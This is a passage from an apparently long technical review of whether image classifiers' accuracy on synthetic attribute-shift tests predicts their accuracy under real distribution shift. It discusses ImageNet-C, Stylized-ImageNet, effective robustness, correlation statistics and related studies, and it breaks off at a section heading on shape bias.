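# Does accuracy on synthetic attribute-shift test sets predict performance under real distribution shift?

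## Synthetic and real shifts, and how one is checked against the other

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it meets later. For example, the makers of a kitchen robot might photograph a few dozen kitchens, train a vision model to recognise cups, pans and knives in most of the pictures, and hold back the rest as a test. The model might do well on the test but make more mistakes in a kitchen with darker worktops, a different lamp and enamel mugs of a kind the makers never photographed. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) use such a robot as an example in *Accuracy on the Line*, and note that a low error on held-back pictures is evidence only of low error on new pictures from exactly the same distribution. The model's accuracy on the held-back pictures is called its in-distribution accuracy, but the robot's owner cares about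 its accuracy in her own kitchen.

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, put the idea into a formula. Imagine one set that holds every image training could have supplied, and another that holds every image the shifted test could supply. The intensity of the shift is the share of the second set that lies outside the first:

I = 1 − |train ∩ shift| / |shift|

A value of 0 means that training covered every kind of image in the test, and a value close to 1 means that almost everything in the test is new. Researchers usually can't compute this value for real photographs, because a finite sample does not reveal the full range of possible training or test images. The formula also ignores how often each kind of image occurs. It is still useful for illustrating that the size of a shift depends on what training left out, so the same snowy street can be a severe shift for one model and no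 shift for another.

A synthetic attribute shift is a change in one named property of the test images (background, texture, material, style or weather), made by generating, rendering or editing them. A real distribution shift arises in unmodified photographs or recordings. Measuring accuracy under real shift requires collecting and labelling shifted photographs, which is expensive. Synthetic images are cheaper, and *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes that researchers often treat robustness to synthetic corruptions as a proxy for robustness to natural ones without knowing when the proxy holds. The same doubt applies to the far more convincing images that generators now produce.

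### Four ways to make a shift

The simplest way to create a synthetic shift is to edit the pixels of existing test photographs. A program adds noise, blur or artificial fog, or compresses the file until blocks appear. CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted copy of a small ten-class test set, contains 19 such perturbations. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used 38 on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes. One number sets the strength of the perturbation, and the label usually stays correct because the object stays where it was. Simulated fog and snow crudely imitate changes in weather, but Gaussian noise changes no identifiable property of the scene. It matters here mainly because much of the older evidence comes from tests that average results on noise with results on the other perturbations.

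Cutting and pasting changes the background. An editor uses a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object, to cut the object out and paste it onto another picture, such as moving a dog from a lawn to a beach. In style transfer, a network redraws the photograph in the style of a painting, which keeps the outlines roughly in place but removes the original texture. Both methods have the advantage of starting from a photograph of a real object, but both leave traces. Cut edges may look too sharp, or the light may fall on the dog from the wrong side. A classifier may then fail because of the edges rather than the beach. An unintended change that accompanies the intended one and may be the real cause of the errors is called a confounding shift.

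Rendering produces test images from 3D models instead of photographs. A graphics program can compute an image of a mug from a chosen camera position, lighting and surface material, so an experimenter can change the material from china to steel and keep everything else the same. But someone has to supply a 3D model for every class, and some conditions are hard to render. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) points out that snow is very hard to model in a traditional rendering pipeline.

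Text-to-image diffusion models removed that obstacle. They turn noise into a picture step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. An experimenter can request a goose and then a goose in heavy snow, and can do the same for any class and any condition that has a name. This method gives the experimenter less control, because a new prompt can change the whole composition, including the bird and its pose. The generator can also produce an out-of-class image, such as a snowdrift with no goose that is still labeled "goose". A test that includes this image counts a classifier's correct answer as an error. Experimenters often remove such images with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, but Dünkel and colleagues found that a CLIP filter also removed many valid images that were merely difficult. They also acknowledge that generators inherit associations from their training data,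 so experimenters cannot always attribute a failure to the snow alone.

Dünkel and colleagues compare the sources by how realistic they are, how easily they extend to many classes and conditions, and whether the strength of the shift can be adjusted. By their account, corruptions are extensible and adjustable but unrealistic, rendering is realistic and adjustable but hard to extend, and ordinary prompting is realistic and extensible but applies a shift either fully or not at all. Photographs that people collect are realistic, but they are hard to extend and the strength of their shift can't be adjusted.

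However, generated images that look realistic to a person can still differ in ways that affect classifiers. Friedman and Chowers trained classifiers on images from one region of a generator's input space and tested them on images from another. The two sets looked nearly alike to human viewers, but accuracy fell, and it fell further as the distance between the regions grew. The size of this shift was known, but the shift did not correspond to a named attribute, so it is a poor test of robustness to any particular one.

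### Three sets of real pictures

Most checks of synthetic tests use ImageNet and a few collections of unmodified images that share its classes. Researchers use ImageNet because so many ready-made classifiers exist for it.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built the first of these, ImageNetV2, to see whether a decade of reuse had fitted classifiers to the particular pictures in the original test. They returned to Flickr, the photo-sharing site from which the originals came, and considered only photographs uploaded in a similar period. They followed the documented search queries, gave online workers the original labelling instructions, and drew 10,000 images from those that passed. Although they were trying to produce no shift at all, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best classifier going from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.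 When they restricted the new test to the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level, so the shift seems to consist of slightly harder pictures, though nobody can name the attribute that changed.

ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and a fair comparison of the two uses only those classes. Some of ObjectNet's labels are doubtful, but Taori and colleagues report that a critic who accounted for them still found a substantial drop in accuracy.

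ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes. It counts as a real shift because nobody altered the images to test a classifier. The renditions differ from ordinary photographs most obviously in style, but Dünkel and colleagues observe that shape and perspective also change heavily. Taori and colleagues caution that huge web collections may already contain renditions, in which case ImageNet-R is hardly a shift for models trained on them.

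None of these sets varies a single attribute while holding the others fixed, so they are hard to compare with a synthetic attribute test. If results on a test with generated backgrounds agree poorly with results on ObjectNet, the generated backgrounds may be unrepresentative, or most of the errors on ObjectNet may be unrelated to background.

### Level, drop and order

People who ask whether a synthetic test predicts real performance may want to know any of three things. A buyer with one model wants to know its accuracy level, such as whether it will be right three times out of four in their warehouse. An engineer may want to know the accuracy drop under new conditions, which is in-distribution accuracy minus accuracy on the shifted set. A team choosing one of six models only needs to know how they rank by accuracy.

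A test can get one of these right and another wrong. In the table below, the in-distribution and real-shift figures come from a hypothetical pair of models described by Taori and colleagues, and the synthetic figures are invented.

| | In-distribution accuracy | Synthetic shift | Real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 90% | 75% | 76% |

Model B is more accurate than model A on both the synthetic test and the real photographs. Synthetic accuracy underestimates real accuracy by 15 points for A and one point for B. The synthetic test is misleading about how much accuracy drops. B looks steadier on the synthetic pictures, where it loses 15 points and A loses 20, but under the real shift B loses 14 points and A loses 5.

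The size of an accuracy drop also depends on the baseline. If the experimenter subtracts accuracy on generated snow scenes from accuracy on ordinary photographs, the drop includes any accuracy the classifier loses because the images are generated. If the baseline is generated images without snow, much of that loss should cancel. Published drops are comparable only where the baselines match.

In ImageNetV2, a real shift, every model was much less accurate on the new photographs than on the original test, but Recht and colleagues found few changes in the ranking. The original scores would therefore have helped the team choose among its six candidates, but would have given the buyer too high an estimate of accuracy.

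### Effective robustness

Which of the models in the table is the more robust? B has the higher accuracy under real shift, 76 against 75. But B also started ten points ahead, and models that do better on ordinary tests tend to do better on shifted ones too, so a comparison of shifted accuracies mostly rewards the head start. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract what the head start would lead one to expect. They write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of a model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one, and define effective robustness as

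ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The baseline β is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would reach. It comes from a straight line fitted to the shifted and standard accuracies of models trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, without any special measures for robustness. Before the line is fitted, both axes are rescaled with the logit, log(p/(1−p)), which stretches the region near 100 percent. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

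Recht and colleagues fitted a similar line for ImageNetV2 in plain percentages: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. Applied to the two hypothetical models, the line predicts 68.6 percent for A and 79.7 percent for B. Effective robustness is then 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points for A and 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points for B. The figure for B is rough, since no model used to fit the line scored above 83 percent, but it is clear enough that A does better under the shift than its original accuracy predicts and B does worse.

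Comparing drops in accuracy is simpler and would have led to the same conclusion here, but it can mislead because the line's slope is greater than one. By the formula, a typical model at 60 percent loses 13.6 points on ImageNetV2 and one at 80 percent loses 11.4. Comparing drops would make the second model look about two points more robust, even though its drop is typical for its accuracy. The difference is larger on CIFAR-10, a small ten-class dataset, where Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.69. A model at 85 percent should lose about 14 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set, and one at 95 percent only about 7.

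A model can have a high ρ and still not be worth using, because a training method can lift it above the line by lowering its standard accuracy a lot and its shifted accuracy a little. A useful method raises both ρ and relative robustness, a measure Taori and colleagues use to catch such cases. Relative robustness is the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it.

Effective robustness presupposes a linear relation between models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy under shift. The fit is often very good. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.996, so the line accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in the rescaled accuracies. But on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the shifted test comes from a hospital absent from training, models with 95 percent in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50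 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on the shifted test. The linear relation also failed on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data together with nuisance features can make the relation negative, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse under shift. Reports of effective robustness should therefore include the plot of the accuracies used to calculate it.

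### What a correlation is worth

Studies that compare a synthetic test with a real one usually run the same models on both and report a correlation. Write xᵢ for the score of model i on the synthetic test and yᵢ for its score on the real one. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Pearson correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. The formula subtracts the averages x̄ and ȳ, so a synthetic test that scores every model 30 points too low can still reach r = 1. Correlation doesn't measure this gap, so one needs the average absolute difference between each model's synthetic and real scores.

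Spearman's rank correlation replaces each model's score with its rank. For n models with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only by one swap of neighbours, the correlation is 0.9.

A developer who has to choose between two models may find a probability easier to use. Assume that the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution across models, the two-dimensional bell curve. Pick two models at random and take the difference between their scores on each test. Those two differences also have correlation r, and the tests agree on the order whenever the differences have the same sign. The probability of that is

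1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.85 it comes to about 82 percent, and for r = 0.27 to about 59 percent, where a coin toss would give 50. The mistakes also fall mostly on pairs with similar scores, and those are usually the pairs between which somebody is trying to choose.

The assumption of normality can fail badly. For example, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 12 synthetic and 7 real sets of faces. The synthetic sets show invented people rather than altering one attribute at a time, but the same statistics apply. One synthetic set, SynMulti-PIE, had an average Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the real sets on equal error rate (the error at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally frequent). By the formula, it should order four in five pairs of models correctly,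 but its average rank correlation on the same measure was −0.10, so it was useless for ranking them.

A likely explanation is that a few models did very badly on both tests. Such outliers raise a Pearson correlation but affect a rank correlation much less. Consistent with this, when Borsukiewicz and colleagues repeatedly resampled the models, the confidence interval for SynMulti-PIE's correlation on plain accuracy extended below zero, as one would expect if the correlation depended on a handful of models. Their two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had rank correlations with the real sets above 0.85, only slightly below the real sets' correlation with one another. The correlation between real sets is a sensible ceiling, since a synthetic test should not be expected to agree with a real one better than a second real one does.

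### Agreement from a shared cause

Even a correctly measured correlation of 0.85 may be weak evidence that the synthetic shift resembles the real one, because good models tend to do well on all tests. If accuracy on a synthetic snow test and accuracy on real snow photographs both depend on general competence, they will correlate even if the synthetic snow has nothing in common with real snow.

Partial correlation removes the part that a third quantity explains. Let S stand for the synthetic score, R for the real one and D for in-distribution accuracy. The correlation between S and R that is left after controlling for D is

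(r_SR − r_SD · r_RD) / √( (1 − r_SD²)(1 − r_RD²) )

In an invented example, synthetic and real scores correlate at 0.85, and each correlates at 0.90 with in-distribution accuracy. The partial correlation between synthetic and real scores, controlling for in-distribution accuracy, is then (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.21. Under the same normal assumption as before, the synthetic test would correctly order about 57 percent of pairs of models with the same in-distribution accuracy. The ordinary test set would predict real scores better than the synthetic one, with a correlation of 0.90 rather than 0.85. Using both would raise the correlation only to about 0.905, which is probably too small a gain to justify generating the images.

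The partial correlation is sensitive to r_SR. With the other figures unchanged, it would be zero at an r_SR of 0.81 and about 0.74 at an r_SR of 0.95, where the synthetic test would give the developer a good deal of information. Samples of two dozen models are often too small to distinguish these cases.

Dünkel and colleagues used the method to test whether size itself explained why larger models did better on their generated shifts. In DeiT3, a family of image classifiers in five sizes, the correlation between size and accuracy under shift was −0.358 after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. They concluded that the larger models did better because of their higher in-distribution accuracy, not their extra parameters.

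Whether to control for in-distribution accuracy depends on what the synthetic test is for. Borsukiewicz and colleagues want researchers to be able to avoid using real people's faces. A synthetic set that ranks models as the real sets do would achieve that, whatever the reason for the agreement, so the raw correlation is the right figure. A test meant to measure robustness to snow needs a correlation that controls for in-distribution accuracy, because the developer can already measure that accuracy on an ordinary test set. Taori and colleagues used a method similar to partial correlation in their study of 204 ImageNet models. They excluded the standard models, which they had used to fit the baseline, and compared the other models' effective robustness on synthetic and real shifts. They found at most a weak relation for the usual averages over many corruptions or attacks.

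## 204 ImageNet models tested on corruptions and on real shifts

Most of the case against synthetic proxies rests on the study by Taori and colleagues, who ran 204 ready-made ImageNet classifiers through 213 test settings. Of these, 78 were the standard models that supply the baseline for effective robustness. Another 86 had some intervention meant to make them robust, such as training on distorted pictures or a change of architecture. A further 30 had learned from far more data, in some cases a billion Instagram photographs. (The three counts come to 194, ten short of the total.)

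The study covers seven real shifts. Four are new collections of pictures that share ImageNet's classes: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single "anchor" frames from two sets of videos, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two use the same videos but count a model as wrong if it errs on any of up to 20 similar-looking frames near the anchor. The last is ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs chosen because a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized classifier, got them wrong.

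The synthetic tests are image corruptions, a copy of the ImageNet test set repainted by style transfer (Stylized ImageNet), and adversarial attacks, which compute tiny pixel changes to fool the model under test. The corruptions include everything in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage at five strengths. The 38 corruptions cover only 20 kinds of distortion, because 18 kinds appear twice, once computed in memory just before the test and once as published JPEG files.

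### The correlation on ImageNetV2

Taori and colleagues excluded the standard models and correlated effective robustness on each synthetic test with effective robustness on each real one. On ImageNetV2, the Pearson correlation was 0.24 for the average over image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. If we assume normality as before, ranking two models by their effective robustness on the corruption average would give the right order about 58 percent of the time, and ranking them by their effective robustness to attacks would do so slightly less than half the time.

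A ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram photographs and an EfficientNet-B4 trained partly on adversarial examples have the same ImageNet accuracy, 82.69 percent. The EfficientNet averages 64.9 percent on corruptions, against 60.8 for the ResNeXt, but the ResNeXt has higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 1.59 points against 0.42. A team choosing between them by corruption score would have picked the EfficientNet, which is a little over one point less accurate on ImageNetV2.

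One percentage point of effective robustness is a large difference on ImageNetV2, where nearly all the listed models fall between −1.4 and +2.1 points. Two separately trained ResNet-50s with equal ImageNet accuracy differ by 0.4 points, so there is little effective robustness on this test to predict, and part of it may be noise. The correlation is also uncertain. With 116 independent models, a correlation of 0.24 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.40, but these models are not independent, since many are variants of the same few networks.

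Gu and colleagues had found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and robustness on video frames, but Taori and colleagues got between 0.1 and 0.5 for the same sort of comparison. Taori and colleagues say the results probably differ because the earlier analysis did not fully remove the effect of in-distribution accuracy, and because their own video sets had been cleaned more carefully by human annotators.

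### Single corruptions and the other real shifts

An appendix to the study lists the correlation for each synthetic test. Its averages differ from those in the main text by a few hundredths.

| Real shift | Average of corruptions | Average of attacks | Stylized ImageNet | Best single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.32 | Brightness, 0.56 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.24 | Brightness, 0.48 |
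| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.31 | Gaussian blur, 0.67 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Gaussian blur, 0.57 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.44 | Adversarial attack, 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.31 | Adversarial attack, 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.02 | Brightness, 0.16 |

The corruption average is a much better predictor on video than on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, a difference usually missing from one-line summaries of this study. Taori and colleagues describe the correlations on anchor frames as significant but not very strong, and do not explain them.

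Stylized ImageNet is the study's closest equivalent to a modern attribute test, because it changes texture and style wholesale. Accuracy on it predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet a little better than the corruption average does, but predicts accuracy on video less well. All of its correlations are below 0.5. None of these real sets is mainly a change of style, so these correlations don't settle whether accuracy under synthetic style shifts predicts accuracy under real ones. ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions, would be the obvious set to test this on, but the appendix table leaves it out.

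The weather corruptions have the same problem, since none of the seven real shifts is a change of weather. They also give conflicting results. Robustness to the published snow images correlates at 0.60 with robustness to the worst nearby frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, while robustness to the published fog images correlates at −0.64. Adversarially trained models are a likely cause of the difference, because they are unusually steady from frame to frame but do badly when contrast falls, as it does in fog.

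The high correlations for attacks also need careful interpretation. Adversarially trained models have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which helps to produce the correlation of 0.84. But on average they are 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same models without adversarial training, so someone who chose a model using the best predictor in the table could well end up with a worse one.

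The right-hand column makes the synthetic tests look better than they are, because each entry is the best of 43 candidates, picked after the fact. The correlations also depend on how the images were stored. Gaussian blur correlates with ObjectNet at 0.40 in the published JPEG version but at −0.07 when computed in memory. Since a technical detail that should be minor can change the correlation this much, a gap of 0.1 between two corruptions is weak evidence of a real difference.

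ImageNet-A is a special case. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select its pictures score close to chance. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy adds at least eight on ImageNet-A. After Taori and colleagues accounted for this bend by fitting a separate line on each side, no synthetic test predicted much about performance on ImageNet-A.

### What the authors did not claim

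Taori and colleagues say their results do not rule out that a specific synthetic shift could predict a specific real one. But they reject averaging many corruptions and treating the result as a general measure of robustness. They also say that corruptions and attacks are worth studying for other reasons, such as security.

They also warn that these correlations may not be causal. Brightness is the best predictor for ImageNetV2, but training a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered brightness only raised its effective robustness there from −0.36 to −0.28. A model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost 1 percent of accuracy when tested on such pictures, while an ordinary model lost 12 percent. On video, the specially trained model lost 18 percent and the ordinary model lost 19 percent. Training against the synthetic test can therefore raise the synthetic score with almost no improvement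 on real photographs.

More training data was the only thing that helped on several real shifts, but it did not help consistently. For example, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. According to Taori and colleagues, Djolonga and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions in a smaller parallel study of 40 models on the same real shifts.

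### DeepAugment and ImageNet-R

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disputed an early version of these findings in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. To do so, they built ImageNet-R and a training method called DeepAugment. DeepAugment passes each training image through a network that normally compresses or sharpens images, while randomly damaging that network, for example by zeroing or negating some of its weights. This produces an image of the same object with strange textures and colours. The classifier then trains on both the altered and original images.

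Hendrycks and colleagues combined DeepAugment with AugMix, which mixes simple operations such as shifting and posterising. The combination reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9 to 53.2 percent, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.0 percent. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data reduced the ImageNet-R error only to 62.8 percent. The researchers took these results as clear evidence that synthetic interventions can help under a real shift.

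Taori and colleagues then added both the dataset and the models to their own study, and the result held. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, 13.2 on ImageNet-C corruptions and 0.25 on ImageNetV2. So its corruption score was a good predictor of its robustness on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNetV2.

The correlations follow the same pattern. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness on corruptions correlated at 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Among models with a robustness intervention other than adversarial training, the correlation was 0.76. This subgroup was chosen after the plot had been seen, but it is the one that would matter to a developer comparing augmentation methods.

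A plausible explanation is that corruptions and renditions both spoil fine texture, so a classifier that depends less on texture does better on both. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a case where depending less on texture shouldn't help. They trained classifiers on photos of shopfronts taken in North America in 2019, then tested them on photos that differed in one respect, either the year, the camera or the country. Error roughly doubled on photos from France, where the buildings themselves look different, and none of the augmentation methods had much effect.

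They also compared a synthetic corruption with its real counterpart, which the larger study did not do. They gathered 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracked performance on real blur. The set is small, though, and blur is a simple attribute.

### Choosing the corruptions

If an average over corruptions predicts badly, the choice of corruptions may be the reason. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) point out in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that a benchmark with several kinds of noise and one change of colour mostly measures robustness to noise. They tried to find which corruptions duplicate one another.

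Their method trains one network on each corruption and checks how far the protection carries over. For corruptions a and b the overlap is

O(a, b) = max{0, ½ · [G(a→b)/G(b→b) + G(b→a)/G(a→a)]}

where G(a→b) is how much training on a improves robustness to b, compared with a network trained on clean pictures. If training on noise protects against blur almost as well as training on blur does, and the reverse also holds, the overlap is close to 1 and the benchmark hardly needs both.

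Laugros and colleagues did this for 40 corruptions and clustered them into six categories. Five have a fairly clear meaning (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and colour), and the sixth is mixed. They then built thousands of random benchmarks and measured how well 21 models' accuracy drops on each benchmark correlated with their drops on five real sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

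With six corruptions per benchmark, the mean correlation rose from 0.668 when they came from two categories to 0.716 when they came from six. Using more corruptions raised it further, to 0.748 with three from each of the six categories. In benchmarks of 12 corruptions, an uneven balance between categories lowered the mean from 0.740 to as little as 0.680.

Laugros and colleagues recommend ImageNet-Syn2Nat, a benchmark of 18 corruptions, as an example. Its mean correlation with the real sets is 0.748, compared with between 0.65 and 0.70 for the two established benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. The gain is largest on renditions and sketches. On ImageNetV2, both older benchmarks have higher correlations, at 0.857 and 0.920 against 0.794.

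Those last figures are suspect, because Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 on ImageNetV2 with much the same corruptions. The two studies used different models, but the more important difference is probably that Laugros and colleagues correlated plain accuracy drops. They say their models have comparable in-distribution accuracy, but the set ranges from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram photographs, which Taori and colleagues measured at 69.8 and 84.2 percent on ImageNet.

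A gap of that size can by itself make the two tests agree. In the larger study, the ResNet-18 loses about 35 points on corruptions and the ResNeXt-101 about 21. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts losses of about 12.5 and 11 points, even if neither model has any special robustness. The stronger model therefore loses less on both tests, which raises the correlation between the losses.

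The sample is also small. With 21 models, a single correlation of 0.75 has a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.47 to 0.89. Comparing benchmarks on the same models is more precise, but an improvement of 0.05 is still weak evidence. Balancing the categories is sensible and has no downside, but this experiment can't show whether it would raise the correlation of 0.24, which controls for in-distribution accuracy.

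### Using corruptions to calibrate a confidence measure

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tried to predict a single model's accuracy on new, unlabelled photographs. Correlations across models don't help with this, so they developed their method on synthetic shifts.

A classifier gives each picture a probability for every class, and its confidence is the highest of these. If confidence were perfectly calibrated, its average over a test set would equal accuracy. Under shift it is usually too high. Guillory and colleagues therefore look at how far average confidence falls:

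DoC = average confidence on the standard test − average confidence on the new pictures

DoC stands for difference of confidences. For each model they measure DoC and the true accuracy drop on a range of corruptions, fit a straight line from one to the other, and apply that line to real photographs. Suppose a model's average confidence falls by 20 points on a new set, and on corruptions its accuracy typically fell 1.2 points for each point of confidence. The predicted drop is then 24 points. (These figures are invented.)

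They tested 12 networks on six real sets: three versions of ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ImageNet-R and the sketches.

| Method | Average error on real shifts, in points |
|---|---|
| Assume no drop in accuracy | 23 |
| Take average confidence as the accuracy | 9.2 |
| Subtract DoC from the standard accuracy, no calibration | 7.2 |
| DoC calibrated on noise, weather and digital corruptions | 5.0 |
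| DoC calibrated on blurs and a few other corruptions | 6.6 |

Calibrated DoC cuts the error of plain confidence by nearly half, but only part of that reduction comes from the synthetic images. Subtracting DoC without using any corruptions already lowers the error to 7.2 points. Using corruptions lowers it further, to 5.0 points with one selection and 6.6 with the other. Synthetic shifts therefore help here, but how much depends on which ones the developer chooses.

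The same experiment shows that a purely synthetic check can mislead. One rival method trains a second classifier to tell the new pictures from the old ones and uses how well it succeeds as a measure of the shift's size. The method's error was only 5.2 points when it was calibrated on some corruptions and tested on others. On real shifts its error was 33.5 points, which is worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

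DoC did not help for the network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, probably because that network had already learned to handle synthetic distortions, so its behaviour on them was a poor guide to its behaviour on anything new. On ImageNet-A the error stayed at 38.9 points, but calibrating on real shifts instead of synthetic ones reduced it to 29.3. On the six real sets, the true drop in accuracy was nearly always larger than the predicted one, which is the less safe direction for an error.

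### Newer models and newer tests

All of these numbers come from models built by 2021, and later work has added to them piecemeal. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, analysed more than 100,000 trained models on eight datasets and found that a method that improves generalisation under one shift tends to help under others. Simple augmentations did best overall on both synthetic and real data. These findings are more encouraging than the 2020 result but don't directly rebut it, because that result concerned effective robustness, and a general gain in accuracy would also carry over from one shift to another.

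*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) continues work on estimating accuracy without labels. Its test sets include ImageNet-C, depth-aware corruptions, and real sets such as ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Its classifiers include two CLIP models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between performance on synthetic corruptions and performance in real bad weather for semantic segmentation of street scenes.

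For ordinary classification, the results are less consistent. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers, a newer type of network, trained in different ways. On ImageNet-C, a fine-tuned model scored 75.5 percent, one trained from scratch scored 72.2, and three trained to imitate another network scored between 70.7 and 71.2. The models ranked in a different order on real shifts. With only one fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch, this is weak evidence that the mismatch between corruption and real-shift results in older networks may persist in newer ones.

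ImageNet-C may also be getting too easy to distinguish between strong models. In the tests for *LAION-C* (2025), a set of harsher distortions aimed at models trained on web-scale data, average accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 60 percent or higher. The models scored much lower on the new distortions, and their scores differed more. This wider spread makes the models easier to rank without making the ranking more likely to hold on real photographs.

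The 2020 study also predates test sets made with diffusion models, and all its synthetic images are existing photographs with altered pixels. Generators make larger changes, which may bring a test closer to a real shift or may just add new flaws. A developer can't determine which from the study's correlation of 0.24 for averaged corruptions.

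## Pasted backgrounds and repainted textures

Noise and blur affect a whole picture, but image editing can change just an object's surface or its background and leave the rest of the photograph roughly as it was. Researchers built tests that changed textures and tests that changed backgrounds before they could prompt an image generator for an object in a chosen setting.

### Repainting the texture

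Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made Stylized-ImageNet to test how well classifiers work when texture no longer reveals the class. For each ImageNet photograph, a program picked one of 79,434 paintings at random. The style-transfer network AdaIN then converted both pictures into layers of visual features, shifted the average and spread of the photograph's features to match the painting's, and turned the result back into a picture. A lemur in the photograph keeps its outline and label, but the painting's brushwork replaces the texture of its fur.

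An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five predictions for 92.9 percent of normal test photographs, but only 16.4 percent of stylized ones. The same network reached 79.0 percent on stylized photographs after training on them, so they still contain enough information to identify the object. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels scored 70.0 percent when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but 10.0 percent when trained and tested on stylized ones, so stylizing does remove local texture. Neither result shows how much of ResNet-50's drop is due to the missing texture and how much to the unnatural painted surface that replaced it.

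Geirhos and colleagues had the same problem with silhouettes and line drawings, where a network may fail only because it has never seen such pictures. So they also made cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture indicate different classes. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that four standard networks classified correctly. They then used a slower style-transfer method to apply the textures to the objects, making five images for each pairing of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in total. They excluded the 80 images in which shape and texture agreed from the analysis.

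Shown a cat with elephant skin, a network can answer "cat", "elephant" or something else. Its shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 0.96, compared with 0.22 for ResNet-50 and between 0.17 and 0.43 for the three other networks. Training a ResNet-50 on stylized pictures raised its shape bias to 0.81.

The shape-bias formula ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks. A network that gives ten shape answers and ten texture answers per hundred images scores 0.5, the same as one that gives 45 of each. Shape bias therefore measures a preference between the two cues, and networks with the same shape bias can differ greatly in accuracy.

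Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether style transfer itself was producing the result by cutting texture photographs to the outline of an object, with no repainting. People still preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the size of the bias seems to depend partly on the editing method. The researchers warn that these filled silhouettes are harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly than the repainted images do.

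The paper argues that relying more on shape makes a network more robust. Training on both stylized and ordinary pictures cut the error score on ImageNet-C's corruptions to 69.3, from 76.7 for the ordinary network. But the network with a shape bias of 0.81, which was trained only on stylized pictures, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network.

### Shape bias as a predictor

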